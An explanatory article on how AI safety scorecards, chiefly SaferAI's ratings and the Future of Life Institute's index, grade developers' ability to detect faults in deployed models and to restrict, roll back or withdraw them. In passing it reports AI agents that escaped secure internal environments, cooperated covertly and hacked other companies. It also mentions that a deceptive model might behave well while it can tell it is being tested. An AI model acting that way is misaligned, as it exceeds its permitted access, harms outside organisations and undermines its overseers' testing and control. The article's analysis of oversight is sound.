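# How AI developer safety indices measure the capacity to correct deployed models

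## What correcting a deployed model involves, and who grades developers on it

AI safety indices are public scorecards on which outside organisations grade the companies that build large AI models. Two of the main ones are the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which uses letter grades, and the ratings by the French nonprofit SaferAI, which uses percentages. The items they grade range from tests for dangerous abilities to whistleblower policies. A reader might also hope to learn about a company's correction capacity, which is its ability to detect a fault in a released model, decide to act, change or remove the model everywhere it runs, and confirm that the fault is gone.

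Correction matters because testing before release does not catch everything. *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, gives several reasons. A general-purpose model has too many uses for anyone to test them all, and some faults appear only when the model interacts with other software or faces a determined attacker. Models can also gain abilities after release, as users connect them to new tools or find better ways of prompting them. And a deceptive model might behave well while it can tell that it is being tested.

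### How a model reaches its users

Most commercial models are hosted. Their weights, the numbers set in training that make up the model, are stored on a server, and users send text to the server and get an answer back. Correcting a deployed model depends on the server's operator being able to change what it runs.

People can usually reach the same model through several such routes. The developer has its own app, such as ChatGPT. It also sells access through a programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software send requests to the model, so people may be using it inside Slack or a school tutoring program without knowing its name. Partner companies and cloud providers also provide access, and some run copies of the model on their own machines. The developer's own staff use the model too, often in versions the public has not seen.

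Suppose one version of a model turns out to write working malware whenever a user phrases the request in a certain way. The developer replaces it in its own app within the hour. A business customer whose software specifies the old version by name still gets it through the API. A cloud company that runs its own copy keeps serving that copy until its engineers swap it, and the developer's internal coding agents may keep using the old version for weeks because nobody thought of them as a deployment. An attacker needs only one route that still works, so O'Brien and colleagues advise developers to keep records of who has access to a model, how they access it, who holds a full copy and where it runs, and to require partners by contract to carry out a correction when the developer orders one.

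Such a list should include internal use, which is easy to omit because it has no customers. The reason became clear in the summer of 2026. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) recount in *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* that AI agents at both OpenAI and Anthropic had reached the internet from supposedly secure internal environments and hacked into other companies. One was Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, which OpenAI's agents attacked in July.

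### Five steps

O'Brien and colleagues borrowed their account of the process from cybersecurity and divided it into preparation, monitoring, execution and recovery. A slightly different division into detecting, deciding, acting, verifying and reporting is more useful for judging a company from outside, because each step leaves its own kind of evidence.

Detection depends on post-deployment monitoring, or watching a released model and its use for faults, misuse and new risks. A developer can rerun safety tests on the live model, scan prompts and answers for material such as malicious code, and gather reports from users, outside researchers and the press. Much of the difficulty comes from the volume of alerts, which staff have to sort into real incidents, false alarms and harmless events such as an authorised security test. If alarms go off too often, staff stop treating them as emergencies.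 A patient attacker can also space out attempts so that no single one looks odd.

Someone then has to decide what to do, and the company may lose customers as a result. O'Brien and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which, between one and two in the morning, about 15% of a model's answers are unrelated to the question. An automatic limit, set at 3% unsatisfactory answers, cuts off everyone except a short list of essential users. By five o'clock the security team has found that something is hijacking customers' requests. The chief executive and the head of security are asleep, but the team leader follows a written playbook and orders a full shutdown. If only the chief executive could pull the model, the team would have had to wait. O'Brien and colleagues cite Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any worker on the line stop production, as one way to share that authority.

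Acting on the decision has two parts. Containment stops the harm from spreading and may be as simple as disabling one account. Remediation removes the cause, which can mean changing the model itself and takes longer. Customers who cannot do without the model, such as an emergency service, need a substitute in the meantime. With AI agents, which keep memories and operate other software, even returning to an earlier version takes some work. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) argues for treating it as a tested recovery procedure. A team may have to restore the agent's old configuration, a compatible form of its memory, the matching versions of its tools and the settings that route traffic to it. Some effects cannot be undone, such as a message the agent has already sent. The paper recommends identifying such actions before switching the new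 version on, and controlling them more tightly.

Verification means testing the repaired or replaced model, on every route, for the original fault and for any new faults the repair introduced. It is easy to skip because complaints may stop before the fault is gone. In the case of the hijacked requests, O'Brien and colleagues have the company also keep its earlier models off the market until it knows whether they share the behaviour. They would set an "extremely high bar" for returning a model to service after it has proved capable of catastrophic failure, and would ideally have outside auditors test the fix.

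Reporting comes last in the list, but it should start while the company is still responding, so that government agencies can help and other developers can check their own models for the same fault. The company should also tell its customers, starting with those who have safety-critical uses. Afterwards, it should review why nobody caught the problem sooner. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) recommends that these reviews assign no blame, since the people closest to an incident are then more likely to be honest about it, and that companies run regular simulations so that the lessons aren't forgotten.

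It is uncertain how much of this companies have practised. *AI Security Priorities*, a research agenda from July 2026, calls current incident response (the plans, people and tools a company uses after detecting a harmful event) "fragmented and sometimes improvised". Its proposals include exercises and standard playbooks that have been tested in operation.

### From restriction to withdrawal

The idea of a graded set of corrections, with several options between doing nothing and switching the model off, comes from O'Brien and colleagues, who sorted the corrections into five categories. They drew heavily on a list of safety controls by Shevlane and colleagues from earlier in 2023.

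| Category | Examples |
|---|---|
| User-based restrictions | Blocking particular users; keeping access only for an approved list |
| Access frequency limits | Capping prompts per hour; capping the number of applications built on the model |
| Capability or feature restrictions | Filtering dangerous answers; shortening the text the model can take in at once; ending customers' ability to retrain it |
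| Use case restrictions | Banning high-stakes applications; cutting the model off from web browsing and other tools |
| Shutdown | Pulling the model from the market; powering off its servers; deleting it |

The measures are graded because shutting a model down breaks the products that customers have built on it and, in some industries, could lead to deaths. A company that can only shut a model down therefore has reason to hesitate. With milder measures, it can act early, as a precaution, and combine them to suit the case. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024), which restated the scheme a year later, adds that these measures need continuous logging and thresholds for when to use them.

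Four terms recur in company policies and on the scorecards. One is restriction, which means limiting what a deployed model can do or who can use it, without replacing it. Everything in the table short of shutdown is a form of restriction. Google restricted its Gemini model in February 2024 by pausing its generation of images of people after a fault in those images came to light.

Rollback means replacing a deployed model with an earlier version. In one of O'Brien and colleagues' examples, a developer finds evidence that someone has used its model to design a dangerous pathogen. The developer keeps the model running only for safety-critical customers and moves everyone else back to the previous generation until it has fixed the problem.

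Withdrawal, which some writers call de-deployment, means taking a model out of service because of a problem. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of toxic output, and Meta pulled Galactica, which made things up, after three days. O'Brien and colleagues draw only cautious conclusions from these cases because neither model had been out long enough for other companies to depend on it. They worry that developers will be less willing to pull a model that is built into many products. The developer does not always make the decision. The Future of Life Institute notes that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 on national security grounds, within days of its public release.

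Deprecation is the planned, announced retirement of a model version, and need not involve any fault. Typically the developer names a date after which the old version will be unavailable, and customers move to a newer one before then. OpenAI's retirement of GPT-4o for ChatGPT's consumer users in August 2025 was called a deprecation, though it was poorly announced and took users by surprise. Deprecation uses some of the same systems and procedures as withdrawal, so a company that does it regularly has at least practised removing a model, though not in a hurry.

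### Why open weights cannot be recalled

All of this assumes that the developer controls the server the model runs on. Some developers publish their models' weights, and anyone who downloads them can run the model on their own hardware, where no request passes through the developer's systems. The developer can take down the download page or publish a repaired version, but existing copies remain usable and nobody has to install the repair. O'Brien and colleagues therefore leave such models out of their framework and call the restrictions "largely unenforceable" for them. A developer also cannot control stolen copies.

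Some control remains after a developer publishes a model's weights. Most large-scale use of AI models, including open ones, runs on the computers of big cloud companies, and O'Brien and colleagues suggest that these companies could identify a harmful deployment and shut it down. They could not do this to a smaller model that somebody runs at home. A developer that publishes weights may also host the model, and it can correct the hosted copy as it would any other hosted model.

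The other safeguard is timing. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) advises developers of the most capable models to offer hosted access first, for long enough that serious problems would have appeared, and to publish the weights only as a last step. Developers can also widen hosted access in stages. At the US government's request, OpenAI first limited GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners", then opened it to the public on 9 July 2026 (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta*, 2026). If something had gone wrong, OpenAI could have narrowed access again, which would not have been possible if it had published the weights.

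The Future of Life Institute grades Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, which have all published the weights of flagship models. This complicates grading, because even a good emergency plan at such a company can cover only the copies the company hosts.

### Who publishes the scorecards

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published the first edition of its AI Safety Index in 2024. Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, a member of its expert panel, told TIME that the companies' safety work was "not yet very effective". For the fourth and latest edition, from July 2026, the institute collected evidence on nine companies across 37 indicators, and the panel used it to assign grades from A+ to F. Anthropic came first with a C+ and Mistral last with an F.

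SaferAI published its first ratings on 2 October 2024, scoring six companies from 0 to 5. Chow (2024), in *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds*, reported that Anthropic scored highest with 2.2 and xAI received zero. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, later scored twelve developers for SaferAI by reading their safety frameworks, the published policies on how they will assess and manage severe risks. Scores ranged from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere. SaferAI last updated its ranking in July 2026.

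AI Lab Watch is the work of one person, Stein-Perlman, who launched it as an unfunded project on 30 April 2024 (*Introducing AI Lab Watch*, 2024). He later rebuilt it from scratch with percentage scores for each company. Announcing the new version in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, he wrote that he did not "feel great about the numbers" and saw the site mostly as a collection of information. He last updated it in September 2025.

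The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which began at Stanford University, came out in October 2023, May 2024 and December 2025. It gives companies up to 100 points for making information public, whether or not the information is reassuring. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies, from 95 for IBM to 14 for xAI and Midjourney. Companies that wrote their own transparency reports scored considerably higher than those that left the researchers to search for the information, so part of each score reflects how much effort the company put into reporting.

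None of the four was designed specifically to measure correction capacity, and evidence about it is scattered among items on other subjects. None of the Future of Life Institute's 37 indicators has rollback or withdrawal in its title. The closest are one on major safety incidents and the company's response to them, and another on reporting serious incidents to governments.

### Validity and reliability

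Two ideas from measurement theory help in judging such scores. Validity is the degree to which a score measures what it is said to measure. Reliability is the degree to which the same evidence gets the same score from different assessors or at different times.

One office building has a well-written evacuation plan, with maps and named wardens, that nobody has ever tried. In another, staff have held a drill, and everyone was outside in four minutes. If inspectors award points for the written plan, two of them may read it and both give it nine out of ten. That score is reliable, but its validity as a measure of how fast people would get out of a burning building is doubtful, because the stairwell door might be locked. Timing the drill measures evacuation speed much more directly, but the result can be unreliable if one inspector stops the clock when the last person leaves the building and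 another waits for the roll call.

A safety framework that promises to withdraw a dangerous model is weaker evidence that a developer can do so than a record of how long a rollback took on every route. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that documented commitments may not match practice and that their scoring involves subjective judgment. The Future of Life Institute concedes that it cannot independently verify what companies say about themselves and has to assume that their official reports are truthful. It also lets each panelist decide how much weight to give an indicator, and acknowledges that this freedom is in tension with consistent grading.

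## Scores from reading published safety frameworks: SaferAI

SaferAI bases each company's percentage score on a close reading of one document, the company's safety framework. The assessors look for particular commitments and score how fully and firmly the company has made them. A few of these commitments concern what the company will do if a model proves dangerous after release, and they are the closest the ratings come to evidence about the capacity to correct deployed models.

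### From a document to a percentage

Stelling and colleagues scored Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. All twelve had signed the 2024 AI Seoul Summit commitments, which include publishing a framework, and had published one. SaferAI left out six other signatories that had not published a framework, including Mistral, as well as Alibaba and DeepSeek, which never signed. A developer without a framework therefore has no score, though a stricter grader might have given it zero.

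For each of the twelve, the assessors worked through 65 criteria adapted from risk management in aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries. The team chose them as an ideal to aim at and expected low scores. The criteria fall into four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the total. Risk identification covers how a company works out what could go wrong. Risk analysis and evaluation is about how much risk the company will accept, and what measurements would tell it that it had reached the limit. Risk treatment covers the safeguards and the continuing checks on them. Risk governance covers who decides, who can object and who audits. (The Future of Life Institute now uses the same four names for the indicators in its own section on safety frameworks.)

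SaferAI weights the criteria within each dimension by how important it thinks each practice is. Each criterion has a short checklist, and the company gets a mark of 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. Zero means that the framework contains nothing on the subject, 10% that the company barely acknowledges it, 50% that there is a structured approach with important gaps, and 75% that there is substantial detail with minor gaps. The marks are closer together at the two ends because the team thought that distinguishing no mention from a passing mention took more precision than separating two middling answers.

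Firm wording scores higher than loose wording. Suppose one company writes that it "may consider" restricting a model after a serious incident. Another writes that its security team will restrict the model, names the agency it will notify and describes how it will test the repair. The second company would score higher even if the two behave identically in an emergency, because it has specified its response in advance and outsiders can compare its actions with its commitments.

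One researcher gave the initial scores for three of the dimensions, and another gave them for governance. Two more then reviewed everything, looking for weak reasoning and for companies that had received different scores for similar text. The team wrote more than 100,000 words to justify the 780 scores, which covered 65 criteria for each of twelve companies. These justifications quote the frameworks and suggest improvements, so anyone who disagrees with a score can look up the passage behind it. However, the procedure does not measure how closely two people scoring separately would have agreed, because the reviewers started from a colleague's scores.

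The paper discloses that SaferAI also contributed to one of the frameworks it graded, that of G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates. G42 came third with 24%. This need not mean that the assessors were generous, because a company that takes advice from the people who design the criteria is likely to produce a document that fits them.

### Why other documents stopped counting

In its first round, in 2024, SaferAI counted everything a company had made public, including research papers and the system cards that developers publish with new models. By July 2025, when Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) covered a new round, SaferAI was scoring only the safety frameworks.

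Stelling and colleagues give three reasons for the change. First, a framework is a formal commitment to continue a practice, while a system card or paper may describe something the company did only once. For example, Anthropic described in 2022 how it had searched its models for unknown dangers through open-ended attacks. If that practice is not in the current framework, an assessor cannot tell whether Anthropic still does it. Second, counting these other documents would be unfair to small companies, which publish far less than large ones and so have fewer chances to earn marks. Third, system cards vary so much in depth, even within one company, that the team could not compare them consistently.

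These are good reasons if the aim is to compare commitments. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both scored lower in 2025 than in 2024. Both publish a great deal of safety research, so the narrower reading may have lowered their scores, but SaferAI also changed its scale, which makes the two years hard to compare.

The change excludes much of the evidence that a company can correct a model, because that evidence lies outside its framework, for example in incident reports, notices to customers and records of old model versions. A company could now publish a detailed account of how it found a fault, pulled the model and tested the repair, and get no credit for it unless the framework also committed the company to act that way in future. A second policy document may not count either. Anthropic published a separate "Frontier Compliance Framework" in December 2025, but SaferAI scored only the company's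 main policy, which it judged more comprehensive.

### What the companies promise

Four of the 65 criteria bear directly on correction. They reflect SaferAI's view that a framework should work as a set of if-then rules. If a model reaches a certain level of dangerous ability, its safeguards must reach a matching level of strength. For example, a company might write that once a model can carry out serious cyberattacks, attempts to trick it into helping with one must succeed less than 1% of the time. If the company cannot meet that standard, it should stop until it can.

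The first of the four, numbered 2.2.4, is about this last step. For full marks a company must commit to holding development or deployment whenever its safeguards fall short, explain how it would pause before the risk became unacceptable, and set out a process for taking a released model out of service. Nobody came close. The four highest scorers all received 50%, for rather different promises:

- OpenAI commits to "halt further development" when a model reaches its critical level of ability. Its framework leaves out withdrawal.
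- Anthropic commits to pausing the training of more capable models and mentions withdrawal as a last resort. For models already in use its language is weaker, and it promises to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels".
- Meta commits clearly to stopping development if its safeguards fail, but only for a model that would "uniquely enable" one of the disasters it lists. If a rival's model could do the same damage, the condition might not apply.
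- xAI writes that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks are "material and unjustifiable".

The other eight companies scored 25% or less.

The 50% score shared by the four companies reveals little about deployed models. OpenAI and Meta earned it for promising to stop development. Only Anthropic and xAI mention taking down a system that is already running, and both do so in hedged terms. Stopping development is also easier, since a company can pause a training run without affecting any customer.

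Criterion 3.2.2 covers whether the company keeps checking that its safeguards work. Attackers may find a way round a filter that blocked nearly all dangerous requests at launch, and the company can correct that only if it notices. Anthropic and OpenAI scored highest with 43% each, and six companies got 10% or less. For models under its stricter ASL-3 protections, Anthropic commits to deciding in advance what evidence would show that risk is still within the accepted range, and to reviewing the system "on a reasonable cadence". Meta writes that observing its models in use helps it judge whether its safeguards are adequate.

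Companies promised much less about letting outsiders check the safeguards. OpenAI earned 50% on one part of this criterion for regular outside assessments, but these cover security against model theft, not safeguards against misuse by customers. Nine of the twelve companies scored 10% or below on having outsiders repeat the company's tests of its safeguards. Anthropic scored highest, at 50%, for committing to share its testing materials publicly.

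The if-then rules need numbers to be of much use in an emergency, and the frameworks have few. No company scored above 10% for stating a measurable standard that its safeguards against misuse must meet. In O'Brien and colleagues' hypothetical case, an automatic limit meant that nobody had to argue about whether things were bad enough to act. A company may well have such limits in its internal systems, but outsiders can't tell from its framework whether it does, or afterwards whether it acted late.

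Criterion 3.2.4 covers new kinds of risk that appear after release. Half of the marks are for having a process to find them, and half are for using the findings to update the company's account of what could go wrong. Nine of the twelve companies scored 10% or below on each half. Anthropic, which has the highest total score, got 5% for the criterion. Meta did best, with 50% on the first half for its periodic exercises and workshops on possible threats, and 75% on the second for its readiness to add "entirely new risk domains" and design tests for them. But Meta says the "exact format may vary" and does not fix how often the exercises take place. Its process also starts only once a model can carry out a whole threat scenario, which Stelling and colleagues call a high bar that could miss harmful abilities at lower levels. xAI got 10% on the first half for mentioning that it observes how people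 use its models.

These low marks matter because correction often begins with a problem nobody had thought to test for. An early version of OpenAI's framework described a "dedicated workstream" for adding new categories of risk as they emerged, and stated that its existing list was almost certainly incomplete. The later version that SaferAI scored has no such commitment.

Under the last of the four criteria, 4.1.4, SaferAI looks for a detailed description of the steps a company will take after an incident, including how it will reduce the harm and whom it will tell. NVIDIA got the highest mark, 75%, because it commits to "regular safety drills" that test its emergency plans. Anthropic, G42 and xAI each got 50%. Anthropic commits to developing procedures for pausing training, responding to security breaches and restricting access to a model. xAI describes its responses in more detail than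 most companies but leaves every step to its own discretion. Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Naver and Cohere all scored 10% or below.

NVIDIA's 75% is perhaps the most relevant single score in the ratings, because the capacity to correct a deployed model depends on a practised response. But NVIDIA received it for promising to hold drills. SaferAI did not ask how many drills NVIDIA had held, whether any involved removing a model from service, or how long that took.

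Some other criteria relate indirectly to correction. Companies did relatively well on having a procedure for key decisions about models, with nine of the twelve scoring 50% or more. These scores mostly reflect clear rules on when a model may be released, which a company can have without deciding who may withdraw it afterward. OpenAI's framework goes a little further by letting the board reverse leadership decisions. Repeated testing also matters because models can gain abilities after release. Anthropic earned the only 100% score in the study for specifying how often it would test, based on both the calendar and the computing power used in training. Naver got 90% for testing every three months or whenever performance increases sixfold. Seven companies got 10% or less.

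### Eleven points out of a hundred

SaferAI publishes its weights, so readers can calculate how much each of the four criteria counts toward the total score. A criterion's share of the total is its own weight multiplied by the weight of each group it belongs to. The criterion on holding development or deployment makes up 20% of its group, the group makes up 65% of its dimension, and the dimension makes up 25% of the total, so the criterion's share is 3.25% (0.20 × 0.65 × 0.25).

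| Criterion | Share of total | Highest scores | Lower scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holding development or deployment (2.2.4) | 3.25% | Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI: 50% | Eight companies at 25% or below |
| Checking that safeguards still work (3.2.2) | 5% | Anthropic and OpenAI: 43% | Six at 10% or below |
| Finding new risks after release (3.2.4) | 1.25% | Meta: 50% and 75% on the two halves | Nine at 10% or below on each half |
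| Responding to incidents (4.1.4) | 1.56% | NVIDIA: 75% | Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Naver and Cohere at 10% or below |

The shares add up to about 11%. (The scores come from the paper's main text. Its appendix gives different figures for a few of them.) By comparison, a company can earn 10% of the total just for covering the known categories of risk and justifying any it leaves out. Publishing its models of how those risks might unfold is worth another 4%, more than the entire criterion on stopping when safeguards fail.

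A more generous count, which adds the procedure for key decisions, the frequency of testing, and the two criteria on sharing information with governments and other companies, brings the share to about 15%. A much lower figure could also be justified, because the criterion on holding development or deployment is partly about unreleased models, and withdrawal is only one of the three items on its checklist. If the three count equally, a written process for withdrawing a model is worth about 1% of a company's score. None of the 65 criteria mentions rollback, and none covers how fast a company can act or whether a correction would reach the cloud providers and business customers that run the model.

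Because the four criteria carry so little weight, the total is a poor measure of correction. A company that scored zero on all four would lose at most 11 points, and one that scored very well on them could still rank near the bottom. NVIDIA scored highest on incident response, but its total of 16% is below the median of 18%. Readers interested in correction can ignore the ranking and look at the individual scores.

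Stelling and colleagues calculate that a company that adopted the best practice found in any of the twelve frameworks for each criterion would score only 51% overall. On the four correction criteria, it would earn somewhat more than half of the available marks. The remaining marks would require commitments that none of the twelve frameworks contains, such as a firm promise to withdraw a released model under stated conditions.

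### When the wording changes

A fixed list of criteria lets readers see what companies add or remove when they revise their frameworks. Stelling and colleagues compared the old and new texts of Google DeepMind and xAI, the two companies that issued revisions during their study. They found that both companies had weakened passages without explaining why.

Google DeepMind's clause on monitoring is a good example of this. Version 2.0 of its framework listed the information the company would use to judge whether its safeguards were still working after release: cases of misuse and attempted misuse, the results of continued testing, statistics from its monitoring and escalation processes, and updated analysis of possible threats. Version 3.0, from September 2025, replaced the list with the general phrase "post-market monitoring". The wording on safety cases, the company's written arguments that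 its models are safe enough, also changed, from "will be updated" through further testing and revised threat analysis to "may be updated if deemed necessary".

Under the first version, a regulator or a journalist could have asked for the statistics on escalation, or asked why a known case of misuse had not led to a new safety case. The second version gives them little to ask about, because almost any activity after release would count as monitoring and the company alone decides when an update is necessary.

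SaferAI lowered Google DeepMind's score for monitoring its safeguards because of these two changes, but the effect on the company's total was tiny. The relevant part of the criterion is worth 2% of the overall score, so a drop of one step on the scale, from 90% to 75%, would lower the total by 0.3 of a percentage point. Google DeepMind still has the highest mark of the twelve companies on that part, because its rivals had written even less. That mark is 75% in the main text and 50% in the appendix, where other companies share it.

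The same revision made it less clear who would make decisions. Version 2.0 named three internal councils with a role in governing risk, while version 3.0 refers only to an "appropriate governance function". Version 3.0 also allows Google DeepMind, when deciding whether to deploy a model, to consider how much risk it adds to what competitors' models already pose. However, the Future of Life Institute counts it as progress that Google DeepMind's updated framework covers manipulation, misaligned models and the company's internal use of its own systems.

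xAI published a draft framework in February 2025 and the final version in August. Where the draft had "would", the final text often has "may". In the draft, xAI committed to notify law enforcement "immediately" in certain cases, and in the final version the phrase is "we may notify". It had also committed to having outside experts attack its safeguards to test them, and it dropped that. SaferAI marked xAI down on several criteria as a result, including the one on incident response.

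The timing of xAI's changes is a further concern. The draft set specific limits on dangerous abilities, which the final version lacks. Between the two versions, in July, xAI released Grok 4, which scored above the draft's limits on tests of hacking ability. Stelling and colleagues, who take this from AI Lab Watch, do not claim that xAI removed the limits because of those results. They point out that a company can have honest reasons to change a commitment, such as learning that it had set a threshold badly, and that its internal practice may stay the same or even improve when the public text gets vaguer. Outsiders can't tell without a published explanation. Stelling and colleagues would like companies to publish a log of changes with reasons.

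SaferAI scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025. The largest change of all came after SaferAI had finished its assessment, and Anthropic did explain it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, no longer commits the company to pause unilaterally if its safeguards are inadequate. It contains recommendations for the whole industry, a roadmap for safety work, regular "Risk Reports" with provision for outside review, and an appendix on commitments that relate to competitors. Revisions have followed quickly, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July.

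Stelling and colleagues did not score version 3, but they cite the public reasoning that came with it as proof that a company can change its policy openly. Version 3 would probably score lower on criterion 2.2.4, where the promise to pause training had helped Anthropic score 50%. If it scored zero there and nothing else changed, Anthropic's total would fall by 1.6 points, from 34% to about 32%, below OpenAI's 33%. But other things did change, and the Risk Reports might earn marks for transparency and outside review. SaferAI updated its ranking in July 2026, so Anthropic's current percentage may differ from the one in the paper.

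The Future of Life Institute found in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally when a model approaches a danger threshold, in some cases because of what competitors might do. The four companies that scored 50% on criterion 2.2.4 had mostly made promises about pausing, so that score may already reflect a more cautious industry than today's.

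### What a promise is evidence of

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company's commitments may not match what it does, which could distort any of these scores. A company with strong internal procedures but a thin public document will score too low, while one that writes detailed promises and ignores them will score too high. They mention that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although its framework committed it to sharing the results of its safety tests. They also suspect that public ratings could encourage companies to make promises mainly to improve their reputation.

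SaferAI also admits that it scores whether a process is present, not whether it is any good. A company can get marks for defining a danger threshold even if the threshold is so high that a dangerous model would fall below it. Incident plans have the same problem. A company might describe, in clear, detailed and firm language, a procedure that requires three senior executives to approve a shutdown, but the procedure would be useless if one of them couldn't be reached during an emergency.

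SaferAI defends scoring companies on their published frameworks by arguing that companies ought to document the scored practices in public. Frameworks exist partly so that regulators, investors and the public can hold companies to account, which they cannot do without seeing the plans. SaferAI accepts that detailed commitments may expose a company to legal liability, but considers this exposure part of the accountability that frameworks should provide. It argues that a low score means the framework, taken at its word, probably describes inadequate risk management, whatever the company does in private.

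SaferAI is right to mark down vague frameworks, because vagueness protects the companies that write them. The law has made this argument stronger. Under California's SB-53, a large developer must publish a framework and can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of it, although it remains unclear what would count as a violation. Watchdog groups have begun to compare companies' conduct with their duties under the law. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #77* reports the Midas Project's argument that SpaceXAI, which now develops Grok, may have broken California law by failing to publish transparency information. Groups can make complaints like this only when a company has a public duty that it could fail to meet.

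But this defence of scoring commitments does not make them evidence of ability. The scores give some reason to worry about companies that make promises without finding out whether they can keep them. On 24 of the 65 criteria, the best mark went to a company outside the five that SaferAI regards as leading in model capabilities (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta). Perhaps the leaders could learn from the others. Stelling and colleagues also offer a less flattering explanation, that companies without the most powerful models are under less pressure to carry out what they write, so ambitious promises are easier for them to make. NVIDIA's safety drills could fit either account.

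A more basic disagreement is whether a company that withdraws a promise has become less safe. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, concludes that on balance it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it will not follow. GovAI leaves open whether the new policy will do good overall, which it thinks depends on how Anthropic carries it out and how other companies react. The Future of Life Institute wants Anthropic to reverse the change and restore the pause commitments.

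The two positions depend on different guesses about what Anthropic would have done under the old policy. If it would have stopped training a more capable model while its competitors carried on, then the revision removed a safeguard, and Anthropic would deserve the lower score SaferAI would probably give it. If it would have found a reason to continue, the old policy never provided that safeguard, and the 50% Anthropic received in the earlier assessment was too generous. Reading the two versions can't settle this, because neither shows how Anthropic would behave under pressure.

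## Grades from an expert panel: the FLI AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) uses a much wider range of evidence for its AI Safety Index than SaferAI does for its ratings. FLI's reviewers see test results, news reports, lawsuits and companies' survey answers, as well as safety frameworks. They can therefore consider how a company responded when a released model did harm, which they couldn't learn from a policy document. But each reviewer gives only a few letter grades, and outsiders can't tell how much the company's response to the harm affected them.

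### From evidence to a letter

For the Summer 2026 edition, the institute's staff chose nine companies based on how their models ranked on Arena, a public leaderboard, and whether each company was still investing in the most advanced systems. They also made sure that North America, Europe and Asia were represented. They then collected evidence on 37 indicators in six domains: Risk Assessment (6 indicators), Current Harms (9), Safety Frameworks (4), Existential Safety (4), Governance & Accountability (4) and Information Sharing (10).

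Most of the evidence was public. The staff also sent the nine companies a 35-question survey, and five answered. The staff stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026 and gave it to the reviewers the same day, so it did not cover the US government's suspension of Fable 5 later that month or the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

The reviewers use one grading sheet for each domain. For every indicator, the sheet gives a definition, a reason for including it and a summary of what the staff found about each company. Some sheets also quote relevant laws, such as California's SB-53, as background, but the institute tells reviewers that these laws are not a marking scheme.

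Seven volunteers graded the companies. Five are professors who work on AI, one directs a research centre on AI governance at Oxford, and one founded Encode, a youth advocacy group. Each reviewer graded only the domains that matched their expertise, giving every company a single letter per domain and adding comments if they wished. The grading sheets briefly describe what an A, B, C, D or F means, but reviewers do not grade the indicators separately, and the institute sets no weights for them.

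The institute then converts the reviewers' letter grades to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ and 4.0 for an A down to 0 for an F, and averages them to get a company's score in each domain. For example, if three reviewers give a company a B (3.0), a C+ (2.3) and a D (1.0) for Current Harms, its score for that domain is 2.1. The institute averages the six domain scores to get the company's overall score.

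The table gives the Future of Life Institute's overall grades, along with those for the four domains that contain the main indicators on correction.

| Company | Overall | Score | Current Harms | Safety Frameworks | Existential Safety | Information Sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- | B- | D+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C | C+ | D+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | C | D | B- |
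| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D- | C- | F | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | C- | D- | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | C- | D- | F | D |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | F | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | D- | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | F | D- |

The letter grades in the table are consistent with rounding each company's score down to the nearest grade value. OpenAI's score of 2.28 is just below the 2.3 needed for a C+, although the institute's text gives it a C+ in one place.

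### Five indicators that touch on correction

The index has no indicator named for rollback, withdrawal, deprecation or post-deployment monitoring. The main evidence on correction is spread over five indicators, and a reviewer has to pick it out from material on other subjects.

The most direct evidence comes from the Major Safety Incidents & Response indicator, which the Future of Life Institute added in 2026. The institute's staff list publicly reported incidents in which a company's AI products caused or could have caused serious harm, and describe how the company responded. Of the five indicators, this one depends most on what companies have done, and the institute calls it a "reality check" on the safety measures they publish.

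Some of the incidents involve released models that produced dangerous or abusive output, including chatbots that allegedly encouraged suicide. In others, criminals or spies used a model that was otherwise working normally. But DeepSeek's entry is about an unsecured database and attacks on its servers, Mistral's is about stolen source code, and Z.ai's is about an app that collected too much personal data. Alibaba's is about an AI agent that was still in training. These four cases provide little evidence of how the companies would correct a faulty model already in use.

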